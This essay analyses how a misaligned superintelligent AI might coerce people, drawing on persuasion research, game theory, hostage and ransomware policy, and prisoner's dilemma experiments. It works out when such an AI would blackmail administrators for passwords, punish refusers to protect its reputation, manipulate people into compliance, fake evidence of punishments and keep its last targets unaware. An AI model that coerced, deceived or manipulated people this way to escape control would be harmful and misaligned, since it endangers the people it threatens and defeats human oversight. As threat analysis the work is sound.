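Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, whereas the elite debaters took 95 seconds to send 54 words. When the researchers restricted an AI to roughly human speed and message length, it did about as well as coached debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for an unrestricted one.

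False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when the other side was making things up. An AI willing to deceive people could therefore probably persuade them at least as well as one that kept to the truth, and it wouldn't have to reveal any hostility unless somebody caught it.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading would matter to an AI that needed officials to leave it alone for years, but hardly to one that needed a password once. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also very different from giving away a password, and an AI may not be able to get the people it needs into a long conversation.

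Suppose, for illustration, that persuasion had no downside for the AI and worked on one administrator in five. Its expected value would be 200 per administrator, and a threat would need an 86.8% chance of compliance to beat it, compared with 83.5% if the AI had no other options. But the AI can use both, by trying to persuade everyone and then threatening those who say no. The reverse order would work badly, because people who have just received a threat are unlikely to trust whoever sent it. A patient AI would therefore usually leave threats until last.

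### What threats add

Threats cost very little when they work. If the AI bought passwords from 50,000 administrators for 400 each, it would spend 20 million. If it knew that all of them would give in to threats, threatening them instead would cost it half a million, and it wouldn't have to punish anyone.

But a threat reveals that the AI is hostile. Someone who receives a threat has a reason to warn others, while someone who turns down a job offer usually has no reason to do anything. Even a person who gives in might tell somebody afterwards. Suppose the AI threatens 60,000 people, each with an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of alerting someone who could act against it. The chance that none of them does is less than 0.3%.

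Bostrom points out that an AI might cooperate with people only while this served its goal. While it cooperated, it would have good reason to seem friendly, and threatening thousands of people would reveal its hostility. An AI that no longer needed anyone could take whatever its goal required. Mass blackmail therefore suits an AI that is strong enough to survive open hostility but still needs human work. That stage might be short, and some AIs might never go through it. Blackmailing one well-placed administrator is much less likely to expose the AI, so it could make sense earlier.

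### Predicting a million people

Suppose the AI has reached that stage and could threaten any of a million people. If threatened, 50,000 would comply and 950,000 would refuse. As in the password example, the AI gains 1,000 units of utility when someone complies and loses 10 for each threat it makes. It punishes every refusal, losing another 5,000 each time. It gets nothing from anyone it doesn't threaten. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how real people would behave.

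Suppose the AI can classify 95% of compliers and 95% of refusers correctly. It picks out 47,500 compliers, but there are so many refusers that the 5% it mistakes for compliers add another 47,500 people. Only half of the 95,000 people it has picked would give in. If it threatened them all, it would collect 47.5 million but spend 237.5 million on punishment and lose about 191 million overall, so it threatens nobody.

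Doctors have the same problem when they test for a rare disease, because a test that is usually right can still flag as many healthy people as sick ones. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. If the AI predicted that everyone would refuse, it would be correct for 95% of the million people without finding anyone to blackmail.

At 99% accuracy, it threatens 49,500 people who comply and 9,500 who refuse. That is a compliance rate of 83.9%, just above the break-even rate of 83.5%, so it makes a profit of about 1.4 million, or 24 per threat.

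| Accuracy | Cost of punishing a refusal | People picked out | Share who comply | Refusers picked out by mistake | Result of threatening them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,000 | 95,000 | 50% | 47,500 | −191 million |
| 99% | 5,000 | 59,000 | 83.9% | 9,500 | +1.4 million |
| 99.9% | 5,000 | 50,900 | 98.1% | 950 | +44.7 million |
| 95% | 50 | 95,000 | 50% | 47,500 | +44.2 million |
| 99% | 50 | 59,000 | 83.9% | 9,500 | +48.4 million |

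Better prediction can therefore make things worse for refusers before it makes them better. When punishment costs 5,000, an AI with 95% accuracy leaves refusers alone because blackmail would not be profitable. Raising its accuracy to 99% cuts the number of refusers it mistakes for compliers by four-fifths, but it also makes blackmail profitable, so the AI threatens and punishes the 9,500 refusers it still misidentifies. At 99.9%, the AI makes far more money and harms only 950 refusers.

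The AI might also make more from a mediocre predictor by being more selective about whom it threatens. Suppose it ran two separate tests, each 95% accurate, and threatened only people whom both tests identified as compliers. If the tests' errors were independent, it would threaten 45,125 compliers and 2,375 refusers, and would make about 33 million. In practice, the errors would probably overlap, since someone who wrongly seemed timid on one test would often seem timid on the other. But if the predictor gave a confidence level for each person, the AI could still find some people worth threatening, even if the predictor was wrong about many others.

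The profit at 99% accuracy is also fragile. It disappears if the AI loses an average of 150 per refuser to their resistance, which would happen if one in a hundred refusers sabotaged it and each did 15,000 worth of damage.

### When punishment is cheap

A superintelligence could probably hurt people cheaply, for example by publishing their secrets or emptying their bank accounts. If punishing a refusal costs 50 instead of 5,000, an AI with 95% accuracy makes 44.2 million, even though it threatens 47,500 people who refuse. It would still make a small profit at 54% accuracy.

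The AI also has less reason to improve its accuracy. Raising it from 95% to 99% would spare 38,000 refusers from punishment but increase the AI's profit by only about 4.3 million. If the improvement cost more than about 4 for each person in the population, the AI wouldn't make it, and those refusers would still be punished.

A refuser then has a 5% chance of receiving a threat, compared with 95% for someone who would comply. By the earlier calculation for a single victim, refusing is the better policy only if the threatened harm is less than 19 times as bad for her as complying. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 99 times. A superintelligence could easily threaten harm above either limit.

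Even if punishment took few resources, the AI would lose 7.5 million by threatening everyone, because 5% compliance is slightly below the break-even rate of 5.7%. If 6% of people complied, it would make 3 million without predicting anything.

### Posing as a refuser

People who would give in have an obvious reason to pretend that they wouldn't. An AI with 99% accuracy that has to pay 5,000 for each punishment would lose money on the whole scheme if about 1,430 of the 49,500 compliers it would have picked out fooled it. It would then leave everyone alone, including the compliers who hadn't pretended. The effect would be almost the same if the pretenders became real refusers instead.

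Fooling a superintelligence might be very hard, though. The AI would learn little from hearing someone announce that she never gives in to threats, since anyone can say that. It could also make a small demand backed by a small threat and see who obeys. More convincing ways of pretending tend to make the pretender someone who really would refuse. For example, an administrator might arrange for the password to work only if a colleague in another country also approves, much as banks fitted locks that their tellers couldn't override.

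Compliers who pretend to be refusers can make real refusers less safe. Suppose 6% of the million people would comply, punishing a refuser costs the AI 50, and the AI can initially tell compliers from refusers with 95% accuracy. It would threaten 57,000 compliers and 47,000 refusers. If every complier then learned to imitate a refuser perfectly, the AI could no longer tell the two groups apart, but it would still make 3 million by threatening everybody. The pretence would wipe out most of the AI's profit, but it wouldn't protect any compliers, and it would expose all 940,000 refusers to punishment, 893,000 more than before.

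If only 5% of people would comply with a threat, and they pretended to be refusers, everyone would be protected, because the AI would no longer gain by threatening the whole population. Real refusers therefore can't be sure whether to welcome imitators. When punishing people takes few resources, refusers may do better by making themselves easy for the AI to recognise, even if that means letting it examine them closely.

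When carrying out a punishment would greatly set back the AI's own goals, people who really would refuse its demands have less reason to worry. The AI would threaten people who looked like refusers only if more than 83.5% of them were pretending.

### Making people easier to threaten

These calculations assume that the share of people who would comply is fixed, but the AI might be able to raise it. When punishment costs 5,000, an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy needs a little over 21% of people to be willing to comply. If it raised the share from 5% to 22%, it could make a profit without getting any better at prediction.

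The AI could lower each target's critical risk by asking for less. For example, it could split a large task into thousands of small favours, or ask employees for things that belong to their employers. It could also cut people off from anyone who might advise them to resist, or tell each of them that everybody else had already given in.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes and donations, so their results don't show how many people an AI could frighten into obeying. But they suggest that an AI could make people believe false claims about what it could do or what others had done. Even if the effect soon faded, the AI could make its demand straight after the conversation.

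This weakens the argument that refusers are safe, because a policy of refusing protects an engineer only if it withstands the AI's attempts to change it. An engineer who is predicted to refuse today might comply after a week of conversations designed to change her answer. If the AI could turn a certain refuser into a certain complier for less than 990, it would gain by doing so and then threatening her.

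An AI that could change her mind so completely might persuade her to do what it wanted without a threat. It would have a reason to frighten her first only if fear were easier to produce than agreement, or if her agreement wouldn't last. She could protect herself by refusing to talk to the AI, but that would be difficult for an engineer whose job was to run its power station.

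## Ransom demands and policies of refusing to pay

In the example with a million people, what the AI did to one person had no effect on anyone else. In practice, someone who expects a demand will want to know what happened to the last person who refused one. A threatener with many targets may therefore punish a refuser who will never pay, because others who see the punishment might pay. Governments that refuse to ransom hostages, by contrast, hope that repeated refusals will lead kidnappers to stop taking hostages.

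### The chain-store paradox

Punishing one person to deter the next is harder to justify than it looks. The economist Reinhard Selten showed this in 1978 using the example of a chain store with shops in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either tolerates it or starts a price war that hurts them both. The obvious strategy is to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

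Suppose that, instead of the rivals, 20 people receive demands one after another, and each can see what happened to the people before them. Punishing a refusal leaves the threatener worse off than ignoring it, unless it persuades later people to pay. After the 20th person there is nobody left to persuade, so the threatener won't punish her for refusing. She knows this, so she refuses. Because she will refuse whatever happens to the 19th person, punishing him would achieve nothing. He knows this, so he refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier person, so nobody pays.

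The argument requires a known last target. Everyone also has to know what the threatener gains and loses, know that everyone else knows it, and so on. A superintelligence that published its goals and then demanded help from a fixed list of people would roughly meet these conditions.

### One chance in a thousand

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a very small doubt about the threatener is enough to reverse Selten's result. Suppose the targets think there is a small chance, p, that the threatener is vindictive and will punish every refusal because it prefers to. Otherwise, the threatener loses by punishing but may do so to look vindictive.

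A target gets 0 if she complies, b if she resists and the threatener does not punish her, and b − 1 if she resists and the threatener punishes her, where b is between 0 and 1. If L is her loss from complying and H is the harm from punishment, then b is L/H, Ellsberg's critical risk. She therefore complies if she thinks the chance of being punished for resisting is greater than b.

The last target has nothing to fear from an ordinary threatener, so she complies only if p is greater than b. If p is less than b, an ordinary threatener might punish the second-last target for resisting, to make the last target more suspicious. But if it always punished resistance, she would learn nothing from a punishment and would still resist. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, it punishes just often enough that seeing a punishment raises her suspicion to exactly b. By Bayes' rule, her suspicion after a punishment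 is p divided by the overall chance of punishment, so that chance must be p/b. The second-last target complies if p/b is greater than b, or equivalently, if p is greater than b².

Each extra target multiplies the threshold by b again. With n targets left, including the one now deciding, she complies if

p > bⁿ

If b = 0.5 and p = 1 in 1,000, everyone complies until nine targets remain, because 0.5^10 is below 1 in 1,000 and 0.5^9 is above it. A threatener with 1,000 targets therefore collects from at least 991 of them without having to punish any of those 991, even though each is 99.9% sure that the threatener would lose by punishing them if nobody else were watching.

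| Critical risk, b | Targets at the end who may resist, if p is 1 in 1,000 | The same, if p is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 3 |

A superintelligence that asked for small favours and threatened great harm would be in the bottom row. People would find it hard to be 99.9% sure what such a machine wanted, so a one-in-a-thousand suspicion seems modest.

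The ordinary threatener has a strong reason to punish, because leaving one refusal unpunished would show everyone that it isn't vindictive, and all later targets would then resist, as they do in Selten's game. Kreps and Wilson admit that making reputation this fragile favours their result. They also assume in their main model that the threatener gains more from each act of compliance than it loses by punishing. When it gains less than it would lose, they find that early targets still comply, provided that enough others come after them.

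Whether punishment is worthwhile also depends on the threatener's patience. Punishing someone today costs C and can bring in at most B from each later target. In the earlier example, where B was 1,000 and C was 5,000, punishment can't be worthwhile unless the threatener values each later payment at least five-sixths as much as the one before. If C is only 50, the required fraction falls to about 5%.

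Kreps and Wilson report a remark by the economist Paul Milgrom that targets may comply even if they all know the threatener is ordinary. Each may be unsure whether the others know it, and so may expect the threatener to punish her as a warning to them. For Selten's result to hold again, the targets would also need to know what the others know.

Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome from a model like theirs by choosing the right small doubt to give the players. For instance, the targets might behave quite differently if they also suspected that the threatener couldn't punish anyone. So the model shows that an expected-utility maximiser can have a reason to punish people for the sake of its reputation, but we can't use it to predict how frightened real people would be.

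### Making an example of someone who won't pay

In the main model, everyone would comply if frightened enough. But if one target would refuse whatever happened, like the rock in the nuclear prisoner's dilemma, a threatener that has publicly made a demand of her must punish her or lose its reputation. It therefore gains by punishing her if enough later targets will then keep complying.

Kreps and Wilson also discuss a case in which the threatener doesn't know whether its targets, who are all alike, would rather suffer punishment than comply. An ordinary threatener is then quite likely to punish the first few refusers, because if it let refusals pass, timid targets would pretend to be stubborn.

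Stuart Armstrong's *Blackmail, continued* describes a similar problem in American plea bargaining. Prosecutors threaten defendants with a long list of charges so that they will plead guilty to a lesser one and save the expense of a trial. To keep the threat believable, prosecutors occasionally have to try someone who rejects the offer and secure an enormous sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that she'll reject any such offer doesn't protect herself, because she gives prosecutors a natural candidate for that trial.

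Some readers objected to calling this blackmail, since the prosecutors are using valid laws, but the strategic problem is the same either way.

Punishing refusers only occasionally can be enough because, as with Alice's button, a threat of great harm works even when the chance of punishment is small. In the earlier example, where a punishment cost 5,000, punishing only one refuser in a hundred would lower the break-even rate from 83.5% to 5.7%. A stranger making a single threat would struggle to convince anyone that she had exactly a 1% chance of carrying it out. A threatener with a long public record has less trouble, because people can check how often it has punished refusers.

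Armstrong's argument is about agents that follow updateless decision theory, which is closely related to FDT. If everyone followed it, everyone would refuse and prosecutors would have no reason to make the threat. But most people don't follow it, so he concludes that even a perfect follower must sometimes give in.

He also considers what would happen if everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind. The people who give in would then know that the refusers were different from them, so seeing a refuser punished would teach them nothing about their own prospects. Since punishing refusers would not set a useful example, the prosecutor would leave them alone. A commenter on the post pointed out that the blackmailer must not only recognise refusers but also show the people who would give in that it can tell the difference. Otherwise they might see it let a refuser off and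 expect the same treatment.

A refuser's safety depends partly on whether other people believe the threatener can predict who will pay. If everyone thinks a superintelligence can tell real refusers from pretenders, nobody expects to gain by pretending, so the superintelligence can spare the real ones without losing any payments. If people doubt this, it may have to punish even those it knows will never pay, to deter pretenders.

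An AI could avoid the problem by not making demands of people it expects to refuse, but this works best if the demands are private. Suppose it publicly orders all but one of the engineers at a power station back to work. The others will go back if they decide she was left out because she is unusually stubborn and that they couldn't imitate her, but if they decide that anyone who makes enough fuss gets left out, they'll make a fuss. The AI could leave her alone without the others knowing by messaging them separately and keeping the list of recipients secret.

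Refusers could also try to organise. A commenter recalled reading about an attempt to overwhelm the courts in one American district by getting all the defendants to reject plea bargains, but didn't know how it ended. Since perhaps 90% of cases end in a plea bargain, the courts could face ten or more times as many trials. But each defendant does better by accepting a deal while the others hold out, so the plan is a prisoner's dilemma. Another suggestion was for the group to pay the members who would lose least by refusing. This might work against human prosecutors, who have only so many courtrooms, but it would be harder to overwhelm a superintelligence that could punish a thousand people as easily as ten.

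### Do kidnappers avoid countries that refuse?

Kidnapping provides some evidence about whether refusing demands removes a threatener's motive. In March 1973, members of the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon publicly said the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the group killed both men and a Belgian official. In a review for RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) traces the American policy of making no concessions to terrorist kidnappers to this episode. If the policy deters kidnappers who want concessions, they should take fewer Americans than they would without it.

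The main statistical evidence that making concessions leads to more kidnappings comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. The paper uses records of terrorist kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 to estimate how kidnappers' success in winning concessions affected the number of later kidnappings. Its model allows the rate of kidnappings to jump at dates not specified in advance. The paper gives estimates for three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries with a reputation for making concessions, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

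Kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period studied. Sandler says in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) that a country that gets one hostage back by giving in can expect to lose roughly one more.

The groups differed less in their behaviour than their reputations suggest. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won concessions:

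| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers who held Americans won concessions slightly more often than those who held citizens of the ten countries known for granting them. Some of the concessions for Americans came from other governments, and some from the Reagan administration, which secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. The true rates may be higher, since governments often deny paying.

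Another difficulty is that ransoms fund kidnappers as well as encouraging them. Jenkins notes that the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while guerrillas in Argentina could raise more than that with one kidnapping. Kidnappings might increase after a ransom because the kidnappers can afford more of them, even if they haven't learned anything about who pays. A superintelligence could also grow stronger with every demand that people met, which would give people a reason to refuse even if refusing didn't deter further demands.

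Jenkins doubts that the American policy has deterred kidnappers. A University of Maryland database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 cases involving Britons, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusing to pay, are at the top of the list. The 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, the US military academy, also found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. The groups seem mostly to have taken whoever they had the chance to take. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* (2017), which announced an analysis of 1,185 Western hostages, questioned the usual argument for refusing to pay.

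These counts are weak evidence against deterrence, because there may be more Americans in dangerous places and more groups that hate the United States. Kidnappers took only about eight Americans a year on average, which makes any trend hard to see. Brandt and his colleagues asked how many more Americans kidnappers would have taken if the United States had made more concessions, which we can't learn from a ranking of nationalities. Sandler agrees that Americans would be the main target whatever their government did, but thinks more would have been kidnapped if it had paid.

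Jenkins lists several reasons why kidnappers might ignore a policy of refusal. Some have never heard of it. Remote tribes or lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings. Others don't believe it, which is understandable after the arms sales to Iran. Many don't care, because they can get what they want even if the government refuses to pay. A gang can get cash from a family or an employer, and a terrorist group may want publicity, revenge or a human shield.

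Refusing can also shift the threat to other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government gave in, and its concessions grew. It released 15 prisoners in return for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Jenkins thinks, with some hesitation, that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it. This makes sense, because one payment proves to kidnappers that a target can be made to pay, but they can't tell from one refusal what the target or her employer will do next time.

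The policy has done hostages serious harm. According to the West Point study, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. The groups' hatred of the United States probably explains some of the difference. But Jenkins also says that kidnappers with several hostages may kill some of them to make the remaining families or governments pay quickly. In that situation, a known policy of refusing makes a hostage more likely to be killed, because her captors don't lose a ransom by killing her.

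Catching kidnappers seems to reduce kidnapping more than anything else. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Killing terrorists seems to have worked less well. Brandt and his colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally didn't curb kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalists.

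### Ransomware and the British payment ban

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money for returning it or keeping it private. These criminals mostly want money, so refusing to pay ought to affect them more than it affects terrorists.

Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. Chainalysis estimates that victims paid about $820 million in 2025, the second annual fall in a row, and that fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. These are a vendor's figures, and the payment rate is hard to measure because many victims don't disclose attacks. In Britain, just over 300 businesses voluntarily reported ransomware attacks to the government's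 fraud service in the past year, and officials believe that many more went unreported. The government's figure that 43% of British businesses suffered an attack in 2025 covers all kinds of cyber attack.

Ransomware attacks can be profitable even if seven victims in ten refuse to pay. A gang can punish a refusal at almost no cost, by leaving the files locked or publishing them, so it only has to recover the cost of the attack. If it demands $200,000 and 30% of victims pay, it collects $60,000 per attack on average, so any attack that costs less than this is worthwhile. If only 20% paid, the limit would fall to $40,000, and the gang would give up its more expensive attacks but continue the cheaper ones.

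Britain plans to ban ransomware payments by the public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The Cabinet Office announced the plan on 3 December 2026 in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, which argues that criminals won't bother to attack organisations that can't pay them. The ban isn't yet law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* says that it will go into the National Security Bill, but that the government gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would be enforced.

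Private companies outside critical infrastructure will still be free to pay. According to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*, medium and large businesses will have to report an attack within 72 hours and tell the authorities if they pay. In July 2025, the UK government had also proposed requiring businesses outside the ban to notify it before paying, but it didn't mention this in its December announcement.

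Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents to the government's consultation supported the ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered. Specialists have been more doubtful. At an early 2025 workshop run by RUSI, a London defence think tank, some of the 38 participants thought the ban wouldn't reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunistic and don't single out Britain. They also thought British victims were probably less than a tenth of the world's total. If British victims provided 5% of the gangs' income, and the ban covered a third of that, the gangs would lose less than 2% of their income.

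The ban may also change less than it appears to. An executive at a security company told Infosecurity Magazine that many public bodies already had policies against paying. He expects gangs to turn to organisations that the ban doesn't cover, much as guerrillas in Argentina turned to companies.

A legal ban on paying should be more convincing than an announcement, because the victim can't simply change its mind. But how convincing it is depends on the penalties. Suppose a hospital would lose £10 million if its systems stayed locked, a gang demands £1 million, and paying has a one-in-five chance of failing. Paying then saves the hospital £7 million on average. If its managers cared only about money and had an even chance of escaping detection, a fine for paying would have to be more than £14 million to stop them. Most hospital managers would presumably obey the law anyway, but a gang has to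 be confident of this before it will leave them alone.

### An extortionist that knows who will pay

Kidnappers and ransomware gangs often attack before they know whether anyone will pay, which is one reason refusing to pay has protected people so little. That reason wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that could accurately predict who would pay. But if attacks took almost no effort or resources, it might attack everyone without predicting, as the gangs do.

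A superintelligence that only wanted payment should also be easier to deter than a terrorist group. It would know about the policy of refusing to pay, and it would gain nothing from the publicity that terrorists get by holding someone whose government won't pay. Many of Jenkins's reasons for doubting deterrence therefore don't apply to it. But catching kidnappers seems to work better than refusing to pay them, and it might not be possible to catch a superintelligence.

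A superintelligent maximiser would also look for ways round a policy of refusing to pay, such as threatening individual employees, who may give in even if their organisation won't. Britain's ban on ransom payments would stop a hospital from buying back its files, but it wouldn't stop a frightened administrator from handing over a password to protect his own secrets.

A superintelligence might not need to punish someone who refuses to pay in order to make an example of them. Other targets respond to what they believe happened, so a convincing fake video could frighten them as much as a real punishment. Faking one would probably take fewer resources if real punishments took a lot, and it wouldn't require the AI to harm anyone. But if people found out, they would doubt every later example. An AI that could punish people easily would have little reason to take that risk.

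An AI that expected to replace its human workers would eventually have only a few left to threaten. As the table shows, these last targets would have the most reason to resist, because the AI would soon have no one left to influence by carrying out its threats. But they would have to know that they were the last, and an AI that wanted them to keep working would have good reason not to tell them.

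## Computer programs that extort human players

Researchers can study extortion in a laboratory by making the same demand of many people and measuring what each of them loses by refusing. They usually do this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. Over many rounds, the players can avoid mutual defection by rewarding each other for cooperating.

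For decades, the best-known strategy for this game was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It gets about the same score as its opponent. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) surprised game theorists by showing that a player can also enforce an unfair division of the rewards.

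### How the extortion works

Two players who defect for ever score 1 a round, so call anything a player averages above 1 her surplus. An extortion strategy holds the program's surplus at a fixed multiple of its opponent's. The program needs to remember only the last round, which determines its chance of cooperating in the next. These are the chances that Press and Dyson give for a multiple of three:

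| Last round | Program's score | Opponent's score | Chance that the program cooperates next | Change in its cooperation | Its surplus minus three times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

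The last two columns show why this works. If the program has just cooperated, its probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 11/13 for the next round, a drop of 2/13, or 4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Each change is 1/26 of the number in the last column, so the last column must average zero too. The program's average surplus is therefore three times its opponent's, however the opponent plays.

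Against a player who always cooperates, the program ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. She averages about 1.91 points a round and the program averages 3.73. If she cooperates at random in half the rounds, she averages 1.52 and the program averages 2.56. If she always defects, the program soon stops cooperating and both average about 1, so the program gains nothing from extortion. Compared with always cooperating, always defecting lowers her score by 0.91 a round and the program's by 2.73.

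The program can't raise the multiple indefinitely. At a multiple of ten, an opponent who always cooperates gets only 1.31, and her reward for cooperating shrinks towards zero as the multiple grows. The program's own score can't exceed 4.33.

A program with no hope of influencing its opponent would simply defect. Compared with that, an extortionate program offers to cooperate but demands a lot in return, so it isn't quite making a threat in the sense used so far, although everyone calls this extortion. Defecting against someone who refuses also leaves it no worse off in that round, but it loses the chance of a fairer deal. If it could get 3 a round from everybody by playing fair, and people either cooperated fully or refused outright, it would do better by extortion only if more than 73% of them cooperated.

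Press and Dyson point out that refusing to be extorted makes sense only if the program might change. If the opponent simply adjusts towards whatever scores best, the program's owner can leave it running unattended. An opponent who realises that the owner could change the program may refuse in the hope of better terms, which turns the game into an ultimatum game. But if the owner has left the program to run unchanged, refusing only hurts them both.

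Extortion programs also do badly against each other. In a comment published with *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak note that if each of two players guarantees itself twice the other's surplus, neither gets any surplus. This is because two amounts can each be twice the other only if both are zero.

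### People who refused

A player who cared only about her own score would do best to give in to a program that never changes. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people do. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing, the usual scores at ten cents a point. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a computer.

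Two of the programs were extortionate. The strong one took a surplus three times the student's, and the mild one took one and a half times. The other two were generous. They cooperated in the first round, always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and bore more than their share of the loss whenever cooperation broke down. In theory, the students would earn most by always cooperating, whichever program they faced, and the extortionate programs would then earn more than the generous ones.

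Each extortionate program beat its human opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The strong extortionate program averaged 19.2 cents a round and the strong generous program 23.7. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

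A student who cut her cooperation with the strong extorter by ten percentage points lost about 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost about 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues see this refusal to cooperate as a form of punishment. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

Some of the students may not have meant to punish anyone. The extortionate programs defected in the first round and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a student had to cooperate first, and risk getting nothing, to discover that cooperating earned more. A student who merely copied the program's last move would soon have ended up in permanent mutual defection with the strong extorter. The students behaved somewhat like this, cooperating 81.1% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22.0% otherwise. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous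 programs were just as complicated and offered similar financial incentives. The incentives were similar, but a generous program sometimes restarts cooperation by itself, which makes it much easier to learn from.

Whatever their reasons, the students who held out were still open to cooperation, and nearly everyone cooperated at least occasionally with a generous partner. The students who held out resembled targets who will trade but won't be exploited, and a program that could recognise them would have done better to offer a fair deal.

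### When people give in

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had needed more time, or had resented being exploited by what they took to be a person. They recruited 256 students and divided them into eight groups of 32. Each group played either the strong extorter or the strong generous program, for at least 60 or at least 500 rounds. The researchers told some groups that they were playing a fixed computer program, and told the others only that their opponent was fixed.

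The extorter outscored the generous program in just one of the four settings, when the game was long and people knew they were playing a program. It averaged 2.943 a round, compared with 2.263 for the generous program, and people's cooperation with it rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the short game, the two programs scored about the same when people knew they faced a program. When people didn't know, the generous program won at both lengths, and in the long game they cooperated less and less with the extorter, so more experience alone didn't lead them to give in.

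The program's score can be compared with the most it could have earned from someone who always cooperated, and with the 3 a round that two fair partners would get.

| Extorter and setting | Average score | Share of the possible surplus it collected | Share it needed to beat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, 60 rounds, people not told (Hilbe and colleagues) | 2.08 | 47% | 87% |
| Strong, 60 rounds, people not told (Hilbe and colleagues) | 1.92 | 34% | 73% |
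| Strong, 500 rounds, people told (Wang and colleagues) | 2.94 | 71% | 73% |
| The same, last 60 rounds | 3.13 | 78% | 73% |

Even in the setting that suited it best, the extortionate program averaged slightly less over the whole game than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. It looked so successful partly because the generous program did badly, as it loses a lot when people defect against it. Extortion beat mutual cooperation only towards the end, after people had learned to cooperate.

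It isn't clear why telling people about the program mattered so much. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. But the instructions also made it clear that the program was fixed, so participants had good reason to think that holding out wouldn't change it. If people gave in because they don't mind unfairness from machines, they might give in to a superintelligence too, unless they came to see it as someone who was treating them badly. If they gave in because they thought resistance was pointless, a superintelligence would first have to convince them that it wouldn't bargain.

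Power also helps an extorter. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) describes games between people in which some players had more power. In the treatment that allowed players to be replaced, 13 of the 29 stronger players became extorters. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other 16, and their partners got 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. The partners cooperated no less than people with fairer partners did. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between assigned programs, because the stronger players chose their own strategies, and some may have chosen extortion because their partners were easy to exploit. Still, it makes sense that people accept a bad deal if they could lose their place in the game.

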